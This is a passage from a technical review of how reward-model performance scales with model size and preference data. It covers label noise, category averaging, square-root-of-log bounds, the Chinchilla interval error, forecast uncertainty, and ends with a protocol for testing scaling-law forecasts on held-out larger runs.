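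| Inserted factual errors | 51.9% to 77.5% | 78.3% to 81.0% |
| Off-topic or incorrect responses | 63.8% to 76.3% | 78.9% to 83.1% |
| Subtly flawed responses | 62.5% to 69.4% | 81.3% to 84.9% |

On the factual-error set, the larger model gains 26 points without style control and 3 points with it. On Chatbot Arena votes, style control increases the gain from 0.2 to 1.4 points. In the adversarial sets, the flawed response probably tends to have the more impressive style, so fitted coefficients that penalise that style can correct some of the smaller model's errors.

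Style control doesn't help a policy trained on the raw scores, so the curve without it is the relevant one for a team that plans to use the scores as they are. The style-controlled curve is useful for finding out whether the scores contain information about preferences beyond length and formatting.

Removing test pairs can also change a curve. The team dropped all of Claude 3 Haiku's answers from one coding set after noticing erratic results. Correctness and length had a correlation of −0.62 in those answers, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for the other three models' answers. The exclusion seems reasonable, but the team made it after seeing the results, so it would be useful to have the curve both with and without Haiku's answers.

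### Noisy labels or different preferences

Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective curves stayed flat because the test labels are noisy and because forum voters have different preferences from the people and models that labelled the tests. The evidence supports the difference in preferences more strongly.

Forum votes are also subjective and noisy, yet accuracy on held-out forum pairs kept rising. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge predicted held-out Reddit votes well. In both cases, the training and test labels came from the same kind of voter.

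The forum-trained models also had room to improve on the subjective tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 million forum pairs matched 63.1% of Chatbot Arena votes, while a public 70-billion-parameter reward model called Athene matched 66.4%. Label noise limits both models equally, so the forum-trained one had not reached the highest accuracy that the noise allows.

Fine-tuning results suggest that models learned something useful from forum training even where the curves were flat. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs alone matched 62.2% of Chatbot Arena votes. With forum training beforehand, it matched 65.5%. A small number of labels closer to the target preferences was enough for the forum training to improve the match.

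Best-of-N results depend on the judge's preferences. The team generated 256 responses to each prompt, then had the reward model pick one and an AI judge rate it. With the 72-billion-parameter model, results on the benchmark AlpacaEval peaked after 0.6 million forum pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions tell the judge to value conciseness, results kept improving until 10 million pairs. The reward model picked shorter responses as its training progressed, which suited Arena Hard's judge better than AlpacaEval's.

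Removing noise from the training data did not help much either. Discarding forum pairs on which two existing reward models disagreed with the votes raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes only from 63.1% to 63.6%. A model trained on the pairs that one of these reward models most strongly disagreed with scored 37.3%, so reversing its choices would give 62.7%. The paper argues that apparent contradictions in the votes reflect genuine human preferences. But the team chose pairs whose labels reversed an existing reward model's ranking, so the same result could occur if all those votes were mistakes.

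Reward models trained on data other than forum posts also score low on subjective tests. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) built pairs of creative texts that differ in appeal but not in objective quality. Reward models that return a score were right on 52.7% of pairs, and models with 27 billion parameters did worse than ones with 7 billion. Generative judges that reasoned first reached 81.8%, so the labels cannot be mostly noise. The size comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size unless the models had the same training data and recipe.

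### Gains that depend on the dataset and the benchmark

The same problem appeared earlier with ordinary preference datasets. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from four datasets. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset generally rose, at a rate that varied by dataset. On RewardBench, more data did not improve the score for most combinations of dataset and task, and sometimes lowered it.

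The source of the data mattered more than the amount. On RewardBench, UltraFeedback gave the best results for chat, Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data gave the best results for reasoning, and SafeRLHF gave the best results for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' dataset.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF but only 10% to 25% of Bai and colleagues' data. The 95% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that ends at 70% reaches the threshold at 66.5%, with more than a sixth of its improvement over guessing still to come.

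In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained rising RewardBench scores without preference labels. They split mathematical web text into openings and continuations, and trained reward models to score each opening's true continuation above the other continuations in the same batch. The training text was 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 passages. With 32 passages in a batch, each opening provides 31 comparisons, or roughly 220,000 pairs in total.

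A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 overall, up to 16.1 in mathematics and up to 5.4 in safety. Each figure is the largest gain at any point in training. The categories probably peaked at different times, because their separate peaks would average 8.5 points across the six domains, more than the reported 7.7. The baseline is also uncertain. The untrained reward model averaged about 26% across five random seeds, with a 95% interval of 22.3% to 29.7%.

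The paper shows learning curves but fits no formula to them. It also reports final scores for four base models.

| Base model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.8 | 57.0 |

On the original RewardBench, doubling the model size adds about 3.5 points for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen2.5. On RewardBench 2, it adds 1.9 for Llama and 8.8 for Qwen2.5. The two families therefore appear to scale alike on the first benchmark but not on the second. Two sizes per family are too few to fit a curve, and the largest model used batches of 8 passages instead of 32, so its higher score may not be due to size alone.

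These gains are consistent with the flat results from Shen and colleagues. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model started close to the 25% expected from guessing, where even a weak signal can help. It finished at 36.2%, while a model of the same size trained on Liu and colleagues' curated preference pairs scored 74.7%.

### Averaging over categories

Even a single test set can combine different trends. Wang and colleagues divided their held-out forum pairs by whether voters preferred the longer or shorter answer. Where voters preferred the longer one, accuracy reached 82% very early and then stayed about the same. Where they preferred the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Halving the share of pairs in which the shorter answer won would therefore halve the slope of the overall curve, with no change to the model.

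Averaging also changes the shape of a power law. Suppose the loss in category k is E_k + A_k · x^(−α_k), and the category has weight w_k in the overall score. The average loss is

L(x) = Σ w_k E_k + Σ w_k A_k x^(−α_k).

The first sum is a constant, but the second is a power law only if all the exponents are equal. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the average excess loss at any point is minus the average exponent, with each category weighted by its share of the remaining excess loss. Categories with large exponents soon have little excess loss left, so the average exponent falls towards the smallest one.

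The table gives an example with two equally weighted categories, whose exponents are 0.5 and 0.1. All values are excess losses. The last two columns show curves fitted to the averages at 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million pairs.

| Preference pairs | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.1 | Average | Pure power law | Power law plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
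| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| 10 million | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The pure power law has an R² of 0.99 on the three fitted points, but its prediction at 100 million pairs is about a third too low. Adding a constant makes that prediction too high. The fitted constant is 0.022, even though the true excess loss falls towards zero, because the slow category's excess loss looks almost constant over the fitted range. At 100 million pairs, the average excess loss is already below 0.022.

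*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves a related result for quantities that grow with scale. When a single power law is fitted to such a mixture, its slope is an average of the local exponents over the fitted range, and its predictions beyond that range are too low. The same reasoning applies to a falling loss, so extrapolations of the loss are too optimistic. In an experiment with two kinds of data, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) likewise found that the component with the slowest decay determined the overall exponent.

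The direction of the error is harder to predict when some categories do not follow falling power laws. If performance in some categories gets worse with scale, as in several of Wang and colleagues' tests, the average can fall at first and rise later. If a category starts to improve only in large models, a curve fitted to small models may underestimate how well large models perform.

Averaging across categories is less of a problem for log-linear accuracy, because the average of several straight lines is also a straight line, but this holds only until a category approaches its ceiling. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, accuracy on the RewardBench chat category was above 96% at both 7 and 72 billion parameters, so including it in an average mainly dilutes the gains from the other categories.

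It is safer to fit each category separately and then average the predictions. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) does this for language models, giving each benchmark its own floor, coefficients and exponents. This requires enough models to estimate all those constants. The points on each category's curve are also noisier, because each category has fewer test pairs than the whole benchmark. But the team can weight the predictions to match what its policy will be asked to do, and can change the weights later without refitting.

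## Fit range, uncertainty and tests on larger runs

A curve can closely match the runs it was fitted to and still mispredict a larger one. For example, the two best formulas in a recent study of preference data fit almost equally well but give different forecasts.

### How much reward M pairs can buy

Aouad and colleagues asked how much gold reward a policy can gain from M preference pairs if its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

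The model has a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of suiting a given prompt. The policy knows the labels on M pairs and picks one suitable response. Compared with a policy that knows nothing about the rewards, its average gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

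The proof derives one limit from K and another from M. For K, a standard inequality shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K). For M, the M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. On average, the largest of n independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

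To show that a policy can come close to this bound, the team compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once. This uses at most M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one. The ranking covers far fewer than 2M responses, but the log of √M is half the log of M, so for large M the gain is lower by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they won, which works almost as well when there are many responses.

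For example, if σ and p are both 1 and K is unlimited, the bound is 4.45 with 10,000 pairs and 5.39 with a million, so 100 times as much data raises the bound by 21%. If K is 8, the bound is 4.0 with either amount of data. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM).

Real reward models learn from some responses how to score others, whereas the theorem assumes that all the rewards are independent. The team tested its reward models on new prompts with new responses, where the theorem, read literally, would allow no gain. The team treats p as a rough stand-in for generalisation. The theorem is a reason to try the square root of log M, but the evidence that this form describes reward models has to come from the experiment.

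### The experiment

The team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and grouped the responses into 300 pairs per prompt. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The team then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, using ten dataset sizes evenly spaced in √(log M).

To measure the gain, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-N sampling with many values of N. Each reward model's result is its highest average gold reward over all values of N. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives more weight to responses with higher scores and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They computed it by reweighting the same responses, without training a policy.

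They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the ten gains, using four choices of f. These are the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model with noiseless labels and best-of-N sampling.

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they do not separate log M from √(log M) for this reward model. A test of the difference gave a p-value of 1.000 after adjustment for multiple comparisons. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951, but that difference was not significant either. For the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

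Under exponential tilting with noiseless labels, all four forms fitted worse for the reward model with 4 billion parameters than for the one with 0.6 billion. R² fell by 0.02 for √(log M) and by 0.09 for M. This suggests that gains flatten sooner for larger reward models, perhaps sooner than √(log M) predicts. The team did not test any curve that levels off.

The limit on N could also contribute to the flattening. The largest N, 8,192, corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.0. If a reward model trained on many pairs would peak beyond that point, the experiment understates its gain.

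### What else grew with the number of pairs

The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Someone collecting 600 human labels would normally spread them over many more than two prompts, and Hou and colleagues found that prompt variety matters when the number of examples is fixed.

Each update used 600 pairs and training made a single pass, so the number of updates grew in proportion to the number of pairs, from one in the smallest run to 500 in the largest. The runs were evenly spaced in √(log M), so five of the ten points on the curve come from runs with at most about 7,300 pairs, or roughly 12 updates. With smaller batches or more passes, the same 600 pairs might have produced a better reward model.

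For each reward-model size, the ten runs also start from the same weights and train on the pairs in the same order. Because the learning rate was constant, they could be snapshots of a single run, and the caption to one of the paper's graphs calls them checkpoints. The p-values, including those that favour √(log M) for the larger models, therefore can't account for variation between training runs.

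Two further experiments would separate these effects. One would keep all 1,000 prompts and vary the number of pairs per prompt from 1 to 300. The other would keep the dataset fixed and vary the number of updates.

### A thousand times more data

The choice between log M and its square root makes little difference near the data and a moderate difference far from them. Suppose the gain from 300,000 pairs is 1 and the gain from 600 pairs is 0.25. The table shows both forms, matched at those two points, and a third curve, 2.89 − 3.72 · M^(−0.054), which levels off at 2.89.

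| Preference pairs | √(log M) | log M | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 13,400 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 300,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 million | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| 30 million | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| 300 million | 1.64 | 1.83 | 1.59 |

With 1,000 times more data than the largest run, the first two forms differ by only about 12%, so the choice between them matters little for a rough estimate of how much reward a given dataset will provide. It matters more when estimating how much data is needed to reach a target. A 50% increase over the gain from 300,000 pairs would take 19 million pairs if the gain follows log M and 60 million if it follows the square root. At $1.30 per human-labelled pair, the difference is more than $50 million.

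The third curve differs from √(log M) by at most about 0.002 within the fitted range, so the fit cannot show whether the gain keeps growing forever. The same was true of the three curves through POLAR's points.

The existing runs could provide a better test than R². If √(log M) is right, a log M curve matched to the gains at 600 and 30,000 pairs would overestimate the gain at 300,000 pairs by about 4%. Aouad and colleagues fitted all ten points together, so they did not make this comparison.

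### An interval fifty times too narrow

A forecast should include an uncertainty interval, but that interval can be wrong. In the best-known case of such an error, Hoffmann's team reported that the compute-optimal size of a language model grows as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked this by reconstructing 240 of the more than 400 training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. They refitted the formula and estimated its uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 240 runs at random from the 240, with repeats allowed, refitted the curve, and repeated this 4,000 times to see how much the constants varied. The 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the reported one. An interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 runs.

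The cause was that Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the value being minimised so small that the optimiser stopped too early. During the bootstrap, each refit barely moved from its starting point, so the refits all gave nearly the same estimates.

The early stop also affected the constants. The original fit implied about 70 tokens of training text per parameter, while the refit gave about 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla and the one its other two methods supported. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added further error, changing the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

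*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later confirmed the wider interval by reading the points from the graph more precisely. It found a width of about 0.045 and a central estimate close to 0.50, which still supports the main conclusion that model size and data should grow together.

### Putting an interval on a forecast

For a pure power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, ordinary regression gives a simple formula. Let u be the logarithm of model size, let ū be its average over the n fitted runs, and let s be the typical scatter of the runs around the line. The standard error of a forecast at u* is

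s · √(1 + 1/n + (u* − ū)² / Σ(uᵢ − ū)²).

The 1 represents the scatter of the new run, 1/n the uncertainty in the height of the line, and the last term the uncertainty in its slope. The last term grows with the squared distance from the middle of the fit range, so the standard error grows in proportion to the logarithm of scale far from the data.

The next table shows the formula's results for POLAR's size curve, assuming five evenly spaced models and a scatter of 0.5%. The last column shows the earlier alternative curve, with a constant of 0.30, which fits the same range almost equally well.

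| Parameters | Forecast | 95% interval | Curve with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.343 | 0.334 to 0.354 | 0.352 |
| 70 billion | 0.311 | 0.298 to 0.325 | 0.335 |
| 1 trillion | 0.278 | 0.262 to 0.295 | 0.322 |

From 70 billion parameters onwards, the alternative lies outside the interval. The formula assumes that the pure power law is correct, so the interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. Extending the fit range to smaller models would narrow the interval only slightly. If the five models covered a 400-fold range of sizes instead of a 20-fold one, with the largest still at 1 billion parameters, the interval at 7 billion would shrink from about ±2.9% to ±2.4%.

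Small models also need more tuning. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law in their small language models when they tried 4 training configurations per size, and needed 256 per size to get an accurate law.

Zhao and Ren point out that adding a constant to the curve widens the interval further, because the constant and the exponent trade off against each other. Lourie and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the same kind of law to independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimated constants varied widely.

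Whether two fits share a constant can reverse a practical conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs, the trailing design eventually overtook the other if each had its own constant, but not if they shared one. They trusted the comparison near the data more than either extrapolation.

The bootstrap works for any curve but needs a reasonable number of runs. With only five runs, 58% of the random draws contain at most three distinct runs, which is too few to test a curve with three constants. About a third of the draws omit the largest run.

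Small studies can instead keep every run, shuffle the errors around the fitted curve, add them back and refit. *M3* (2026), a study of models for financial-market data, did this with 20 runs, and the 95% interval for one exponent still ran from 0.26 to 0.51. It had only one run per setting, so even this interval leaves out the variation between training runs.

Measuring that variation requires training runs with different seeds. Two or three runs at one size give a poor estimate of the spread, but researchers can combine the estimates from several sizes if the spread looks similar across them. To account for sampling error from the test set, they can resample whole prompts, recompute every model's score on the same resampled set and refit the curve.

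In each round of a complete simulation, the researcher resamples the prompts, picks one seed at random for each size, refits the curve and adds a random amount of run-to-run variation to the forecast. The middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval. Repeating the simulation with each plausible curve shows how much uncertainty the choice of curve adds.

An ordinary bootstrap measures only the uncertainty in the fitted curve. Bryant and Liu warn that using it for forecasts understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out how far a new run might fall from the curve. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), variation between models accounted for most of the width of the intervals for benchmark scores, so fitting to more data would narrow them only slightly.

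Bryant and Liu recommend measuring forecast errors directly. They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the lowest 40%, predict the rest and record the errors. They then raise the cutoff by 5% and repeat until it passes 85%. They use the range that contains the middle 90% of these errors as the interval for new forecasts.

This method captures errors from a badly chosen curve as well as from noise, but it needs at least 19 errors for a 90% interval. A study with five model sizes that used at least three of them for each fit would get three errors. The method also assumes that the new forecast resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it extrapolates much further than they did.

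### Predicting the largest run

The most convincing test is to fit the curve to the smaller runs and predict the largest. In a particularly clear example from particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to models trained with up to 3 × 10^18 operations, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. Because these five models were trained after the fit, their results could not influence the choice of curve.

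Bryant and Liu's experiments show why a close fit can't replace such a test. They compared three formulas by their typical error in log loss on small language models trained on children's stories.

| Formula | Error on the fitted runs | Error on held-out runs with more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| Chinchilla formula extended to repeated data | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Original Chinchilla formula | 0.137 | 0.167 |

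Videau and colleagues tested formulas on 112 held-out language-model runs with high compute. The average error was 0.60% for their own formula and about 3.9 times as large for the original Chinchilla formula. Their formula was the most accurate in nearly all their tests, but in one it fitted the data best and gave the worst predictions.

Krajewski and colleagues applied the test to accuracy, which makes their study especially relevant to reward models. They trained language models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy on 12 benchmarks using models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations. On held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the average error was 2.0 percentage points for their simple power law and 2.5 for the more flexible curve. Each curve had the lower error on six of the 12 benchmarks.

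The simple curve's error varied widely between benchmarks, from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on grade-school mathematics problems. Its average relative error was 4.7%, more than twice the 2.0% in the earlier comparison with two-stage methods. That comparison may have used fewer benchmarks, since the six multiple-choice benchmarks alone average 1.9%. Forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed by benchmark, and they did not include calibrated intervals.

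A prediction error of two percentage points is small when accuracy rises from 30% to 80%. The same error could make a prediction for a reward model useless, because in Bai and colleagues' helpfulness equation, a two-point gain requires four times as much data.

Such forecasts often have no regular trend to rely on. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on whether pretraining loss predicts a language model's performance on specific tasks. Only 39% of cases closely fit a linear trend, and apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely.

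Similarly, a forecast based on Wang and colleagues' smallest reward model would have missed the largest one's gains on objective tests.

### No comparable test for reward models

No one who has published a scaling law for reward-model size or preference data seems to have tested it by predicting a larger run. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-N formula at larger N, but not on larger reward models or datasets. Bai and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and the POLAR team reported how well their curves matched the runs used to fit them.

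The POLAR team could do the test without training new models by comparing the losses of its two released models with the fitted curves. But those models used different batch sizes, so a forecast could fail because of the training recipe rather than the curve.

Raychev and colleagues state that their formula for policy ratings is not an out-of-sample prediction, but their published ratings allow a rough check. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, a straight line through the results for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges, extended to 14 billion, underestimates the rating by about 80 points for judges that answer immediately and overestimates it by about 180 for judges that reason first. These are large errors for a judge less than twice as big, given that the average gap between the two types of judge was 107 points on the same measure. Some of the error may be chance, because each setting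 had only one training run.

The nearest example in later-stage training is *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), in which Tan, Geng and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the paper's 2025 version, they fitted a formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and extended it to the 72-billion-parameter model. The curve matched well, but they had first adjusted two of its constants using that model's training run. The result therefore tests whether learning curves keep the same shape as models grow, not whether the formula could have predicted the largest model's performance before training.

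A held-out run is also a better test of the curve's form when it is much larger than the fitted runs. Suppose the curve with a constant of 0.30 is right for POLAR, and a researcher fits a pure power law to the points at 50 and 473 million parameters. The power law's prediction for the 1-billion-parameter model would be off by only 0.002, which is about the typical error of the fit, so the wrong curve would pass the test. At 7 billion parameters, the two curves in the earlier table differ by 0.009. Tests at that size are rare, perhaps because training a 7-billion-parameter model would take 3.8 times as much compute as training all five smaller models together, if they all used the same amount of data.

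### A protocol

1. Write down the decision that the forecast should inform, the run it concerns and the largest error that would still be acceptable. If the decision depends on one point of accuracy, an expected error of two points is too large.

2. Choose the metric and the test pairs, and set aside enough pairs to detect the smallest difference that matters. Estimate the loss floor or accuracy ceiling from repeated labels if possible.

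3. Train at least five sizes over as wide a range as the budget allows, plus a larger run for the test. The jump from the largest fitted run to the test run should be as big as the jump from the test run to the intended one. To forecast a 70-billion-parameter model, for example, fit models of up to 0.7 billion and test at 7 billion.

4. Keep the recipe fixed or tune it equally well at every size, and check the learning rate at both ends of the range. In a study of data, record the number of prompts, updates and passes for each run, and vary them separately in a few extra runs.

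5. Train three seeds at two or more of the smaller sizes to measure the variation between runs. If possible, repeat the largest fitted run as well, because it has a strong influence on the slope.

6. Before looking at the test run, fit at least three curves: a log-linear form, a pure power law and one that levels off. Start the optimiser from many different points and make sure that the best fits agree. Record each curve's forecast and interval, including the variation between seeds and the sampling error of the test set.

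7. Train the test run and compare it with the recorded forecasts. A curve passes if the result lies inside its interval and the error is within the limit set in step 1. It should also do better than a straight line through the last two fitted sizes. If the interval is so wide that almost any result would pass, the test says little about the curve.

8. Refit the curves that passed, now including the test run, and forecast the intended run. Report the full range of their intervals. If none passed, use the runs to compare recipes or datasets at the sizes tested, but do not extrapolate.

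9. Publish every run's score, the fitting code and the constants with enough digits to reproduce the forecast. When the intended run is finished, publish its result next to the forecast, even if the forecast was wrong.
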